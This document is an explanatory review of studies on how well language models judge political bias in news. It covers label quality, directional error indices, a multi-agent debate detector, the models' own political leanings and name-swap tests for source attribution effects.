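If 40% of the articles labelled left or right were even-handed reports from partisan outlets, a perfect reader would call them "centre", score 73% and appear to show centre collapse. But 78% of the left and right articles would have to be even-handed for a perfect reader to score as low as Sonnet's 48%.

People also match the labels too often for that to be likely. Wang and colleagues had two trained researchers label 60 short news excerpts from 20 events, and their labels matched the outlets' ratings 90% and 82% of the time. GPT-4o's matched 41% to 45% of the time on the full set of 17,166 excerpts. The comparison is rough because the team chose the 60 by hand. Both researchers also chose "centre" more often than it appears in the ratings, so some of the models' centre verdicts are probably reasonable. Flaws in the labels seem to explain some of the low scores, but not most.

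Reference labels can be weaker still when a model produces them. Shah and colleagues trained smaller models to detect several kinds of bias, and the best reached an F1 of 0.89 on political bias. But the labels came from GPT-4o mini, so the score measures agreement with that model, including any false alarms it raised. The researchers also discarded every article in which GPT-4o mini found no bias, so the smaller models were never trained or tested on articles it labeled unbiased.

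### Higher scores and newer models

GPT-4o is older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet it scored 62% on articles from the same collection. The two studies used different samples and prompts. Wang and colleagues' scores for GPT-4o ranged from 51% to 68% depending on the prompt. The lowest score came from a prompt that had the model criticize and revise its first answer. A prompt with a long list of signs of bias also did slightly worse than one with short definitions of the three labels. The models' 48% came from one particular prompt, and a better one might have raised it.

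Accuracy on a three-way label also counts near misses as complete failures. Wang's team scored left as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, and GPT-4o's average error was 0.42. It mislabelled 38% of the articles, so the average would have been 0.38 if every mistake had been one step out. The extra 0.04 means it confused left with right on only about 4% of articles, and the rest of its mistakes were between the centre and one side.

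*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared five models' partisanship scores with average human scores for 250 television news segments. R² was 0.82 to 0.84 for Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and about 0.75 for Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. A close fit is easier to achieve here because scores on a continuous scale get credit for near misses, and because averaging several people's scores removes some of their individual quirks.

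Few studies have tested newer models. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to label 8,296 AllSides articles. It aimed to estimate the collection's average lean with as few human labels as possible, not to rank the models. Even with labels from all three models, the method needed an average of 483 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (all left) to 1 (all right). These are low-cost models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may score higher than any model above.

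### A debate with a burden of proof

Models do much better at deciding whether a single sentence is biased. Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026), in *MABPD*, built a system from three "agents", all of them the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, with different instructions:

- The bias agent looks for problems such as loaded language and exaggeration.
- The evidence agent extracts suspect phrases and unsupported claims. It has a list of 793 loaded terms and another of 234 ordinary ones, such as "interest rate", that it must not flag.
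- The framing agent identifies the angle, such as conflict or "us against them".

A fixed formula combines the agents' findings into a score. The system labels a text neutral if the score is low and biased if the score is high and the evidence is strong. Unclear cases go to a one-round debate, in which each agent submits a claim, a confidence from 0 to 1, up to five quotations from the text, and a likely counter-argument.

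The weight of each agent's claim is its role weight × its confidence × an evidence factor. The role weight is 0.50 for the bias agent and 0.25 for each of the others. The evidence factor depends on how many passages the agent quotes:

| Quotations | Factor for a claim of "biased" | Factor for a claim of "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 |
| One | 0.6 | 1 |
| Two | 0.85 | 1 |
| Three or more | 1 | 1 |

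A claim of bias without a quotation therefore counts for nothing. A claim of neutrality keeps some weight, because a search that finds nothing is itself some evidence. Joshi and colleagues give this example:

- The bias agent says "biased" with confidence 0.80 and three quotations: 0.50 × 0.80 × 1 = 0.400.
- The evidence agent says "biased" with confidence 0.70 and two quotations: 0.25 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.149.
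- The framing agent says "neutral" with confidence 0.60 and one quotation: 0.25 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.150.

The weights add up to 0.699. Claims of bias account for 0.549 of that, a share of 0.785, which is well above the 0.50 needed for a verdict of "biased". If the bias agent had been just as confident but quoted nothing, its weight would have been zero. The share would then have been 0.149 ÷ 0.299, or 0.498, just short of the threshold.

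The program guards against invented evidence by checking that each quotation appears in the text, though it accepts some partial matches. This check cannot show that the quoted words are biased or that they are the reporter's own. A verifier then reviews the verdict and may change "biased" to "neutral", but not "neutral" to "biased".

### How well the debate works

The team tested the system on an expanded, 4,121-sentence version of BABE, the set of sentences labelled by trained annotators. On the 1,000 sentences reserved for testing, it reached a macro-F1 of 83.4%, the average of the F1 scores for biased and neutral sentences. MAGPIE, a model trained on labelled examples, scored 84.1%. *HierBias* (Li, Yan and Dong, 2026) reports 85.3% for another trained model, on a different split of the data. In a separate check, three doctoral students labelled 150 texts without seeing the system's answers,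 and the system matched their majority verdict 89.3% of the time.

Removing the debate lowered F1 for biased sentences by 9.3 points on the full dataset and 10.6 on the test sentences. Here are the errors on the full dataset:

| Version | Biased sentences missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bias agent alone | 1,057 | 136 |
| Three agents, no debate | 792 | 112 |
| Full system | 341 | 288 |

The debate found another 451 biased sentences but also raised 176 more false alarms. Despite its strict burden of proof, it flags more sentences because the rules that decide unclear cases without a debate are even stricter.

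These results do not show that the evidence rule itself helps. Joshi and colleagues did not run the same debate without the rule, which they call the most informative next comparison. A better model may also provide much of the gain. Qwen 3.5 122B reached a macro-F1 of 80.5% on the test sentences from a single prompt, only 2.9 points below the full system. The debate used nearly seven times as many tokens as a single agent but still cost under one cent per text.

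### Why sentences score higher than articles

The debate system's 83.5% accuracy on BABE is higher than the best model's 48% on AllSides partly because BABE has fewer possible answers. Always answering "biased" would be right for 56% of the BABE test sentences, while a constant answer would be right only 33% of the time on AllSides. But the gap remains under kappa, which corrects for this difference. Kappa is 0.67 for the debate system on BABE and 0.22 for Sonnet on AllSides.

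The tasks also require different judgements. People who label a sentence as biased are usually reacting to something in it. One of the BABE sentences says that the concept of changing one's sex is "of course, nonsense", and a model can quote those words. An article's lean depends more on which facts and sources it includes, so it can favour one side without using any loaded words. The labels differ too. Trained annotators judged the individual BABE sentences, whereas an AllSides label may reflect the outlet more than the article.

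Joshi and colleagues also ran their system on 644 articles that people had labelled as hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) or not, after cutting the 206 longest to their first 600 words. The system classified 75.0% of the articles correctly. It caught 88.8% of the hyperpartisan articles, but only 61.4% of the articles it flagged were hyperpartisan. The team suggests that the system flags opinionated writing too readily. An article can also contain a few biased sentences without being hyperpartisan, so some of the false alarms may have correctly identified bias.

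An editor should therefore not assume that a tool with a good score on sentences will judge articles equally well.

### False alarms on neutral reports

The debate system's false alarms on BABE were mostly factual reports of partisan events, in which the politics came from the people in the story, and neutral reports of disasters and crimes, which are hard to describe without grim words. The evidence rule cannot prevent either mistake, because the strong language is in the text.

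*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examined where people and models disagree about bias in news headlines and Facebook posts on the Israel–Palestine conflict, some of them machine-translated into English. Three researchers sorted the texts into seven categories, including "biased against Israel", "biased against Palestine", "unbiased" and "unclear". They agreed with a kappa of 0.65 to 0.68, then resolved their differences through discussion. GPT-5 matched the agreed label on 55.3% of 2,961 of these texts, with a kappa of 0.34.

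The researchers had detailed guidelines and GPT-5 did not, so the comparison slightly favours them. In a smaller trial, though, adding guidelines did not help. GPT-5 was right 68% of the time without them and 63% with them, on samples that differed somewhat. Most of the texts in that trial were "unbiased" or "unclear", so 68% accuracy gave a kappa of just 0.09.

Banik and colleagues describe several habits that separated the models from the human readers:

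- **Loaded words:** The models reacted to words such as "terrorist" or "occupation" wherever they appeared, while people considered who was speaking and why. RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that the team had trained on the human labels, marked "There are terrorists in my house" as biased against Palestine.
- **Named parties:** The models tended to infer bias against whichever side appeared near negative words. People looked at the writer's stance.
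- **Quotations:** RoBERTa often took a quoted opinion for the writer's own. It marked a headline as biased for reporting Benjamin Netanyahu's statement that Israel would return to fighting.
- **Emphasis and omission:** The models often called a text unbiased when its slant lay in what it stressed or left out.

The team concludes that models detect hostile or friendly language about named parties, not political bias. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-5, because most of the detailed examples come from RoBERTa, and GPT-5 handled texts with several parties better. GPT-5's typical mistake was to default to "unbiased" in subtle cases, which resembles centre collapse.

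The most useful question about each flag in a critique is whose words it quotes. If the words are a politician's or a witness's, the flag needs a further reason, such as the reporter repeating a disputed claim as fact.

### Omissions

Joshi and colleagues read 100 of the biased sentences their system had missed. They attributed the bias in 46 to omission, in 32 to the choice of sources and in 22 to subtle framing. These categories are their own interpretation of why annotators had called the sentences biased. If that interpretation is right, the 78 misses in the first two categories depended on information outside the sentence.

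Careful reading of an article cannot show whether it leaves out an important fact. Suppose a newspaper reports, accurately and calmly, that a school board voted five to four to close two schools because enrolment is falling. That could be the whole story in one town, while in another the reporter left out the board's own forecast that enrolment will recover next year. The two articles could be identical word for word, so neither a person nor a model could tell from the text which one is biased.

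Requiring quoted evidence makes omissions even harder to catch, because missing words cannot be quoted. In the debate system, an agent that correctly suspected an omission but had no phrase to quote would get a weight of zero. One remedy would be to accept a quotation from another outlet's report as evidence. In the school example, quoting a rival paper's sentence about the forecast would let an editor check the suspicion.

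Earlier research supports giving models more context. In *Media Bias Detection Across Families of Language Models*, Maab, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that more context substantially improved bias detection. In the 2020 study of BASIL, a model that used coverage of the same event did better than one that judged each sentence alone, for all three outlets.

Comparing coverage also helps people. When the two researchers in Wang and colleagues' study discussed their disagreements, they looked at how other outlets had covered the same event to help them decide whether a report's framing was slanted or within the normal range of neutral reporting. In *NewsLens*, Bose (2026) built a five-agent system around the same idea, arguing that a political label does not reveal what an article leaves out. He tested it on only 15 articles about four subjects, too few to show how reliably it finds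 real omissions.

Two reports can differ without either being at fault. One reporter may have left out a forecast because it came out after the story was filed, because the story had half the space, or because the forecast turned out to be wrong. A model can list the claims that appear in only one report, but an editor still has to find out whether each claim was true, available by the deadline and important enough to include.

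## Whether the errors favour one side

An editor auditing one article mainly needs to know how often the model is wrong, but someone auditing a whole newspaper also needs to know whether its mistakes favour one side. Some researchers have counted a model's mistakes on articles with known labels. Others have measured the model's own political leaning, which would be a useful shortcut if it predicted the mistakes. The counts are harder to interpret than they look, and a direct test on 26 models found no sign that political leaning predicts mistakes.

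### Counting errors by side

Suppose human raters have sorted 300 articles into left, centre and right, and a model then labels the same articles. These figures are invented:

| | Model says left | Model says centre | Model says right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 left articles | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| 100 centre articles | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| 100 right articles | 5 | 40 | 55 |

*Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes such a table with two Bias Tendency Indices. BTI-1 is the share of left articles that the model calls centre minus the share of right articles that it calls centre, here 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. BTI-2 is the share of centre articles that the model calls right minus the share that it calls left, here 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10.

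Both indices run from −1 to +1. Lin and colleagues interpret a positive value as a sign that the model leans left, even though the labels in the table fall too far to the right. They reason that a left-leaning model places the centre further left than the raters do, so it rates left-wing articles as centrist and centrist articles as right-wing. The hostile media effect works in a similar way in people.

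Neither index includes the 15 articles in the table that the model places on the opposite side, but the average signed error does. If left is scored as −1, centre as 0 and right as +1, the left articles contribute +80 (60 one-step errors and 10 two-step errors), the centre articles +10 and the right articles −50. The total is +40 over 300 articles, so the labels are 0.13 too far right on average. But a model that swapped left and right on every slanted article would still score zero on all three measures, so accuracy should be reported alongside them.

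Small samples make these numbers unreliable. With 100 left and 100 right articles, chance alone can move BTI-1 by about 0.14 in either direction. Reducing that margin to 0.05 takes roughly 750 articles on each side.

### Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Lin and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on two collections of articles. FlipBias has 3,066 articles, with one left, one centre and one right article for each of 1,022 events. The AllSides collection that Kennedy and colleagues later used has 37,554. The model could answer left, centre, right or uncertain.

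| Articles | Left | Centre | Right | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipBias, left | 8.4% | 60.5% | 4.0% | 27.1% |
| FlipBias, centre | 1.5% | 58.9% | 2.4% | 37.3% |
| FlipBias, right | 2.4% | 54.8% | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| AllSides, left | 8.7% | 65.0% | 2.7% | 23.6% |
| AllSides, centre | 2.2% | 69.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| AllSides, right | 2.3% | 55.2% | 22.1% | 20.5% |

BTI-1 is 0.06 on FlipBias and 0.10 on AllSides, and BTI-2 is close to zero on both. The samples are large enough that the BTI-1 values are unlikely to be due to chance. Still, the difference between the sides is small compared with the model's general failure to recognize slant. On FlipBias, the model answered "centre" or "uncertain" for 88% of the left articles and 82% of the right ones.

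A model can make larger errors on particular subjects even when its overall index is small. Lin and colleagues grouped the FlipBias articles into 152 overlapping topics, and BTI-1 ranged from +0.44 to −0.58 among the more common ones. The lowest value was for media coverage of the Trump administration, where the model labelled far more right-leaning than left-leaning articles as "centre". For articles about Barack Obama's policies, it was +0.31. The researchers conclude that GPT-3.5 leaned left on most topics and right on some.

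Much of that range could be noise. The topics averaged 82 articles each. If a topic of that size had 27 left and 27 right articles, BTI-1 would have a standard error of about 0.13, so a few of the 152 topics would miss their true value by 0.3 or more by chance. The topic that scored +0.44 was the use of quotations and citations in journalism, which is not a particularly partisan subject. The −0.58 is too far from the average to dismiss as noise so easily. In the AllSides collection, where topics averaged 348 articles, the common topics varied much less. National security and taxes scored highest, at about 0.25, while trade and world news scored slightly below zero.

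The team also compared five models on FlipBias. The last column gives the share of left and right articles that each model labelled as slanted, including those it placed on the wrong side.

| Model | BTI-1 | BTI-2 | Slanted articles caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 15.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 30.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.04 | 0.25 | 47.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | −0.01 | 0.07 | 19.1% |
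| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | −0.57 | 84.2% |

GPT-4 detected twice as many slanted articles as GPT-3.5, although the two models had the same BTI-1. By Lin and colleagues' interpretation, GPT-4's BTI-1 indicates a left-leaning model, but its BTI-2 indicates a right-leaning one. Mistral appears perfectly balanced on BTI-1, but its other scores imply that it labelled about 65% of the centre articles left and only 8% right, which the researchers interpret as a right-leaning tendency. Llama 2 and Mistral also refused to answer or gave irrelevant answers about 20% of the time.

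All five models are several generations old, so these figures don't indicate which side a current model's errors favour. Similar figures for any model would also be difficult to interpret.

### Other explanations for a positive index

Lin and colleagues say their main assumption is that the errors come from political bias in the model, not from a general inability to judge articles. Their counts cannot test that assumption, because a model with no political bias could produce the same numbers.

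An alternative explanation is that the left-wing articles in the sample are milder. Suppose a model scores lean exactly as the human raters would, from −5 to +5, and calls everything between −2 and +2 "centre". If 60 of the 100 left articles score −1 and the rest −3, while 40 of the 100 right articles score +1 and the rest +3, the model will call 60 left articles and 40 right articles centre. BTI-1 is then 0.20, the same as in the invented table, although the model has treated both sides identically.

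FlipBias may well have this problem. Its right-leaning articles average 794 tokens and its left-leaning ones 1,111, and Lin and colleagues observe that the biased sentences in left-leaning articles usually come late. Slant is easier to miss when it is sparser and appears later in an article. Matching articles by event does not help, because one report of an event can be much more slanted than another.

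Skewed labels would have the same effect. AllSides labels closely follow the outlet, so if left-wing outlets publish more even-handed reports than right-wing outlets, a model that correctly classifies those reports as "centre" will get a positive BTI-1.

Lin and colleagues looked for separate evidence of a lean by giving GPT-3.5 the opening of each FlipBias article and asking it to continue. They measured whether the continuation was closer in meaning to the left or the right article about the same event. For openings of 20 to 160 tokens, 53% to 55% of continuations were closer to the left article, compared with 41% for openings of 320 tokens. When the researchers repeated the comparison with different software for measuring meaning, the shares were 50% to 53% for the shorter openings and 58% for the longest. This is weak evidence that the model leans left, because the two methods found little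 or no lean for the shorter openings and opposite leans for the longest.

An experiment in the appendix comes closer to testing the index itself. The team trained Llama 2 to imitate a right-leaning judge, using 300 articles with the centre ones labelled "left" and the right ones labelled "centre". If the training had worked and the index could detect it, BTI-1 should have become clearly negative, but it only fell from 0.04 to 0.02. Perhaps 300 examples were too few to change how the model labels articles, but the result gives no reason to think that BTI-1 would detect a real lean.

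### How a useless auditor scores zero

An auditor that calls every article "centre" misses all the left articles and all the right ones, so its BTI-1 is 1 − 1 = 0. Its BTI-2 is also 0, because it never calls a centre article left or right, and so it is perfectly fair by both measures. Centre collapse, which Kennedy and colleagues still found in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, therefore makes a model look more balanced than it may be.

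Lin and colleagues' attempts to correct GPT-3.5 show the problem. They tried adding text to the prompt and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on labelled examples. Accuracy here means only how often the model correctly called an article slanted or not slanted.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | BTI-1 | BTI-2 | Slanted articles caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.06 | 0.01 | 15.4% | 42.3% |
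| Definitions of left, right and centre | 0.03 | 0.00 | 9.4% | 38.8% |
| Nine labelled headlines | 0.04 | 0.00 | 7.7% | 38.3% |
| Plea to be unbiased | 0.01 | 0.00 | 6.7% | 37.4% |
| Fine-tuned on left articles | 0.00 | −1.00 | 100.0% | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuned on left and centre articles | −0.17 | −0.41 | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| Fine-tuned on an equal mix of all three | 0.00 | −0.68 | 89.9% | 65.8% |

The plea asked the model to keep its answer "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes". It cut BTI-1 from 0.06 to 0.01, which Lin and colleagues call impressive, though they acknowledge that accuracy fell. The model caught only 6.7% of the slanted articles, down from 15.4%. The gap between the sides shrank mostly because the model had almost stopped labelling articles as slanted. An editor who adds "be unbiased" to a prompt could get the same result and wrongly conclude that the model had become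 fairer.

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect. After training on left articles alone, the model called every article "left". BTI-1 was still a perfect zero because the model called nothing "centre", so the problem showed only in BTI-2. Even after training on an equal mix of examples, the model called about 75% of centre articles left and 7% right.

The gain in accuracy is also smaller than it seems. Two-thirds of the FlipBias articles are slanted, so calling every article "left" scores 66.7%, and none of the fine-tuned versions beat that. On macro-F1, which gives slanted and centre articles equal weight, the equal-mix version scored 51.7%, compared with 40.0% for the version that called everything left.

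Anyone who reports an index of directional error should therefore also report how many slanted articles the model caught on each side, and what an auditor would have scored by giving every article the same answer.

### The models' own politics

Most tests of models' politics place them left of centre. In June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was:

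| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on conservative principles. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Gemini presented both sides 93% of the time. The Decoder cautions that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer is not always a fault.

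Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a Stanford-led study in which researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. The hostile media effect cannot easily explain the Democrats' ratings, because it would have led them to see a slant against their own side.

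The two tests rank the companies differently. Google's models were the least slanted in both, but DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral in the Stanford study and the second most slanted, after OpenAI's, in the Post's. The Stanford raters placed xAI, which makes Grok, second for left-leaning slant, while Grok gave the most right-leaning answers in the Post's test. Newer model versions and different questions could explain these differences. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that other research on Grok also conflicts, with some evaluations placing it in the left-leaning majority and another classifying it as the only right-leaning model of eight.

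A model can also appear centrist because its answers are inconsistent. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), larger models tended towards the libertarian left on the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire with an economic and a social axis. The researchers designed their test so that a model ignoring the content of the questions would land near the middle, so they treated a small distance from the centre as a weak signal, not as evidence of moderate views.

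*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. The first test was Smartvote, a 75-question policy questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare themselves with candidates. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. For the second test, Barmettler asked nine leading models about 48 federal referendums from 2021 to 2026, using a summary from the official voting booklet. Gemini refused almost every question in the main version of this test, leaving eight models to compare.

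On the Smartvote questionnaire, the models agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right. On the referendums, most models were closest to parties in the centre or centre-right. The eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums (a rank correlation of −0.25, far from statistically significant), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

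Barmettler suggests that models may endorse progressive principles but be less likely to support specific laws that carry costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that tends to reject proposals will seem to move towards the centre-right. Grok voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums. It rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative vote. This pattern shows caution about change, but a test with mostly progressive proposals would have made it look like conservatism.

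The language of the question also affected some models' answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral did so on only half.

A chatbot's answers can depend on who is asking. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same questions just before the November 2026 midterms, twice with its memory of their earlier conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. That shift is tiny, and the questions were about candidates and elections, not the slant of an article. Still, an auditor can easily avoid the risk by switching memory off.

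### Do a model's politics predict its errors?

A model could hold left-wing positions and still judge newspapers accurately. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' political positions are linked to how they judge news. They gave 26 models three political questionnaires, ten times each, then had the same models rate about 1,000 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), showing them only the headline and opening paragraph.

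The questionnaire results were stable across the ten runs. All 26 models were left of centre on economics, and 25 of them were in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass. But a model's economic position was almost unrelated to its labelling error on economic news. The correlation was 0.065, so economic position accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation in error.

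Sakhawat and colleagues' averages for each model suggest the same for news in general. Across the 26 models, average signed error is almost uncorrelated with position on the Political Compass, at about 0.02 for the economic axis and −0.04 for the social axis. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest left on the economic axis and Grok 4 the closest to the centre, yet Grok placed articles too far left by an average of 0.38 points, compared with 0.21 for Gemini.

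The direction of the errors is also a problem for Lin and colleagues' interpretation. Their left-leaning model was supposed to label articles too far to the right. In the newer study, 24 of the 26 models labelled them too far to the left, by 0.26 points on average across the group. By Lin and colleagues' reasoning, these models should lean right. However, the Political Compass places all of them left of centre on economics.

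Some of that 0.26 comes from the choice of articles. Slightly more of the slant in the sample was on the right, so a model that called everything "centre" would have had an average error of −0.09. The rest could come from the labels, which the website Ground News assigns to whole outlets. It could also come from a tendency such as classifying support for social justice movements as left-wing, which GPT-4o tended to do in the Media Bias Detector. A model can do that whether or not it favours those movements.

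Sakhawat and colleagues also report that the models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.1% of far-right ones, and suggest that safety training may have reduced the models' ability to recognize far-right content. The far-left figure comes from only 78 ratings, or three articles rated by 26 models. There is far more data for ordinary left and right articles, where the models chose the exact label for 42.4% of the left articles and 25.5% of the right ones. In Lin and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, recognizing right articles more often than left ones.

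The lack of a link is limited evidence. Grok 4 was the only model to score right of centre on economics on any questionnaire, and it did so just slightly, so the study shows little about how a right-wing model would judge the news. Labels for whole outlets also add random error, which can hide a weak relationship. The result is still a good reason not to infer an auditor's errors from its score on a political questionnaire.

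Assigning a model a political persona can change its judgements. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), models with left-wing or right-wing personas checked text for hate speech against political groups. The personas changed how much the models flagged, most clearly in Llama 3.1 70B. Detecting hate speech differs from auditing news, but the result is a reason to avoid prompts such as "read this as a conservative would" unless the auditor wants to compare perspectives.

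Errors can also favour one side without any political preference. *ParlAI Vote* (2025) examined models that predicted how members of the European Parliament would vote from their speeches. Accuracy fell most for two right-wing groups. Members of these groups often criticized proposals they meant to reject, but the models often took the criticism as a wish to improve the proposal. The models also tended to predict a vote in favour when unsure, which led to more mistakes on the right. An auditor that answers "centre" when unsure could similarly make more mistakes on one side if that side's slant is harder to see.

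## Changing the names and keeping the text

When a model makes more mistakes on left-wing articles than on right-wing ones, differences between the articles may be the cause. A swap test rules this out by keeping the text the same and changing only a name, such as the outlet, the author or the party in the story. If the verdict shifts consistently across many articles, the name is the likely cause.

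### Running the test

1. Choose one name to change. If the outlet and the party both change, the auditor cannot tell which one mattered.
2. Replace every trace of it. For an outlet, that means the same clues an auditor would remove for a blind audit, plus the names of well-known staff. For a party, it includes leaders' names and nicknames such as "GOP".
3. Run each version in a new conversation, with the same model and the same prompt. A model that sees both versions together may simply match its answers.
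4. Subtract one score from the other for each article, then average the differences.
5. List the sentences that the model flagged in only one version.
6. Run one version again without changing anything, to see how much the answers vary on their own.

An even-handed model should return the same lean score and the same flags after an outlet swap, but the lean should reverse after a party swap. An article that scores +2 because it praises a Republican governor should score −2 when the same words praise a Democrat, so the auditor adds the two scores and checks that the total is near zero. If the model is instead asked whether the article breaks a stated standard, its answer should stay the same after a party swap.

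### An example with ten articles

Suppose an auditor tells a model first that a left-wing site published each of ten articles, and then that a right-wing site did. The model scores lean on the Media Bias Detector's scale from −5 to +5. These figures are invented:

| Article | "Left-wing site" | "Right-wing site" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
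| 4 | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| 8 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 9 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 10 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−0.4** | **+0.4** | **+0.8** |

The right-wing name moved the scores 0.8 points to the right on average. To see whether chance could explain that, the auditor calculates the standard deviation of the ten differences, which is 1.03, and divides it by the square root of ten to get a standard error of 0.33. For ten articles, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the average, from 0.06 to 1.54. The interval just excludes zero, so there probably is an effect, but it could be trivial or as large as a point and a half. If forty articles gave the same average and standard deviation, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.5 to 1.1.

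A shift can be real but too small to matter. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a shift must be to count, for example large enough to move a typical article from "centre" to "leans right".

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a name shifted five articles two points left and five others two points right, the average difference would be zero. Ignoring the signs avoids this, and gives an average change of 1.0 for the table. But random variation also adds to this average, so the auditor needs the repeat runs from step 6. If two runs under the same name differ by 0.4 on average, the swap accounts for only about 0.6 of the 1.0.

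A third run with no outlet named shows which name had the effect. If its average were −0.4, the left-wing name would not have changed the average, and the right-wing name would have caused the whole shift.

The flags can reveal a double standard even when the scores match. Article 3 scored +1 both times, but the model might have flagged "critics warn" as vague attribution only when the article carried the right-wing site's name.

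### When the facts would change too

Swapping the outlet's name rarely changes the story, but swapping the parties often does. Suppose an article says a Republican senator broke with her party by backing a ban on assault rifles. After the swap, it says a Democratic senator broke with hers by backing the ban, which is false because most Democrats support one. A model that flags the second version is correctly identifying an error, not showing favouritism.

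The evidence can differ as well. A reporter who calls one party's claim "baseless" is fair if the claim is baseless, and the other party may never have claimed anything similar. A swap is fair only if someone who knew the facts, and did not care which side won, would give both versions the same verdict. Stories about obscure local officials suit this test because the model is unlikely to know anything that contradicts the altered version.

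### "A person from China"

The largest experiment on attribution, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), used short opinion statements, not news. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each wrote 50 one-paragraph statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates, Taiwan's sovereignty and labour rights, for a total of 4,800 statements.

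Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1, under ten conditions. In one condition, the prompt did not mention an author. In the others, it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name. The four models each rated 4,800 statements ten times, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

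With the author hidden, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. It fell when the prompt named "a person from China", most of all for DeepSeek, which is itself Chinese. DeepSeek's average dropped by 6.2 percentage points over all topics. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), the drops were:

| Model | Drop in agreement from the blind condition |
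|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 points |
| Mistral Large | 4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | 2.6 points |

In one case, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement by Grok 2 in favour of recognizing Taiwan as an independent state. It gave 85% when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person" and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". Its explanation for the zero was that a Chinese person would be expected to uphold the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

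The effect also appeared with an American author. Grok 2 gave 95% to a statement supporting universal public healthcare by "a person" and 0% to the same statement by "a person from the USA", with the explanation that it did not fit the American system. On the war in Gaza, attributing statements to Chinese people slightly raised the scores DeepSeek and Mistral gave, rather than lowering them. Labelling the author as a language model changed scores by less than one point on average for each model.

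Germani and Spitale suggest that the models infer what someone from a given country ought to believe, then mark down a statement that departs from it. This fits the explanations DeepSeek and Grok gave, and it fits the results better than simple hostility to China would. However, a model's stated reason does not prove what drove its score, and the researchers also consider training to avoid political controversy a possible cause.

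For someone auditing news, the main limitation is that the models rated how far they agreed with a statement, not whether an article was biased. A model can disagree with a fair article and agree with a slanted one. The high blind scores are also less impressive because models had written the statements themselves, when asked for "the right position to hold". The experiment is good evidence that a few words about the author can change a model's judgement of identical text. But it varied nationalities and AI systems, not newspapers, so it gives no estimate of how far an outlet's name would move a lean score. The falls to zero are single ratings chosen as illustrations, and the average effects were much smaller.

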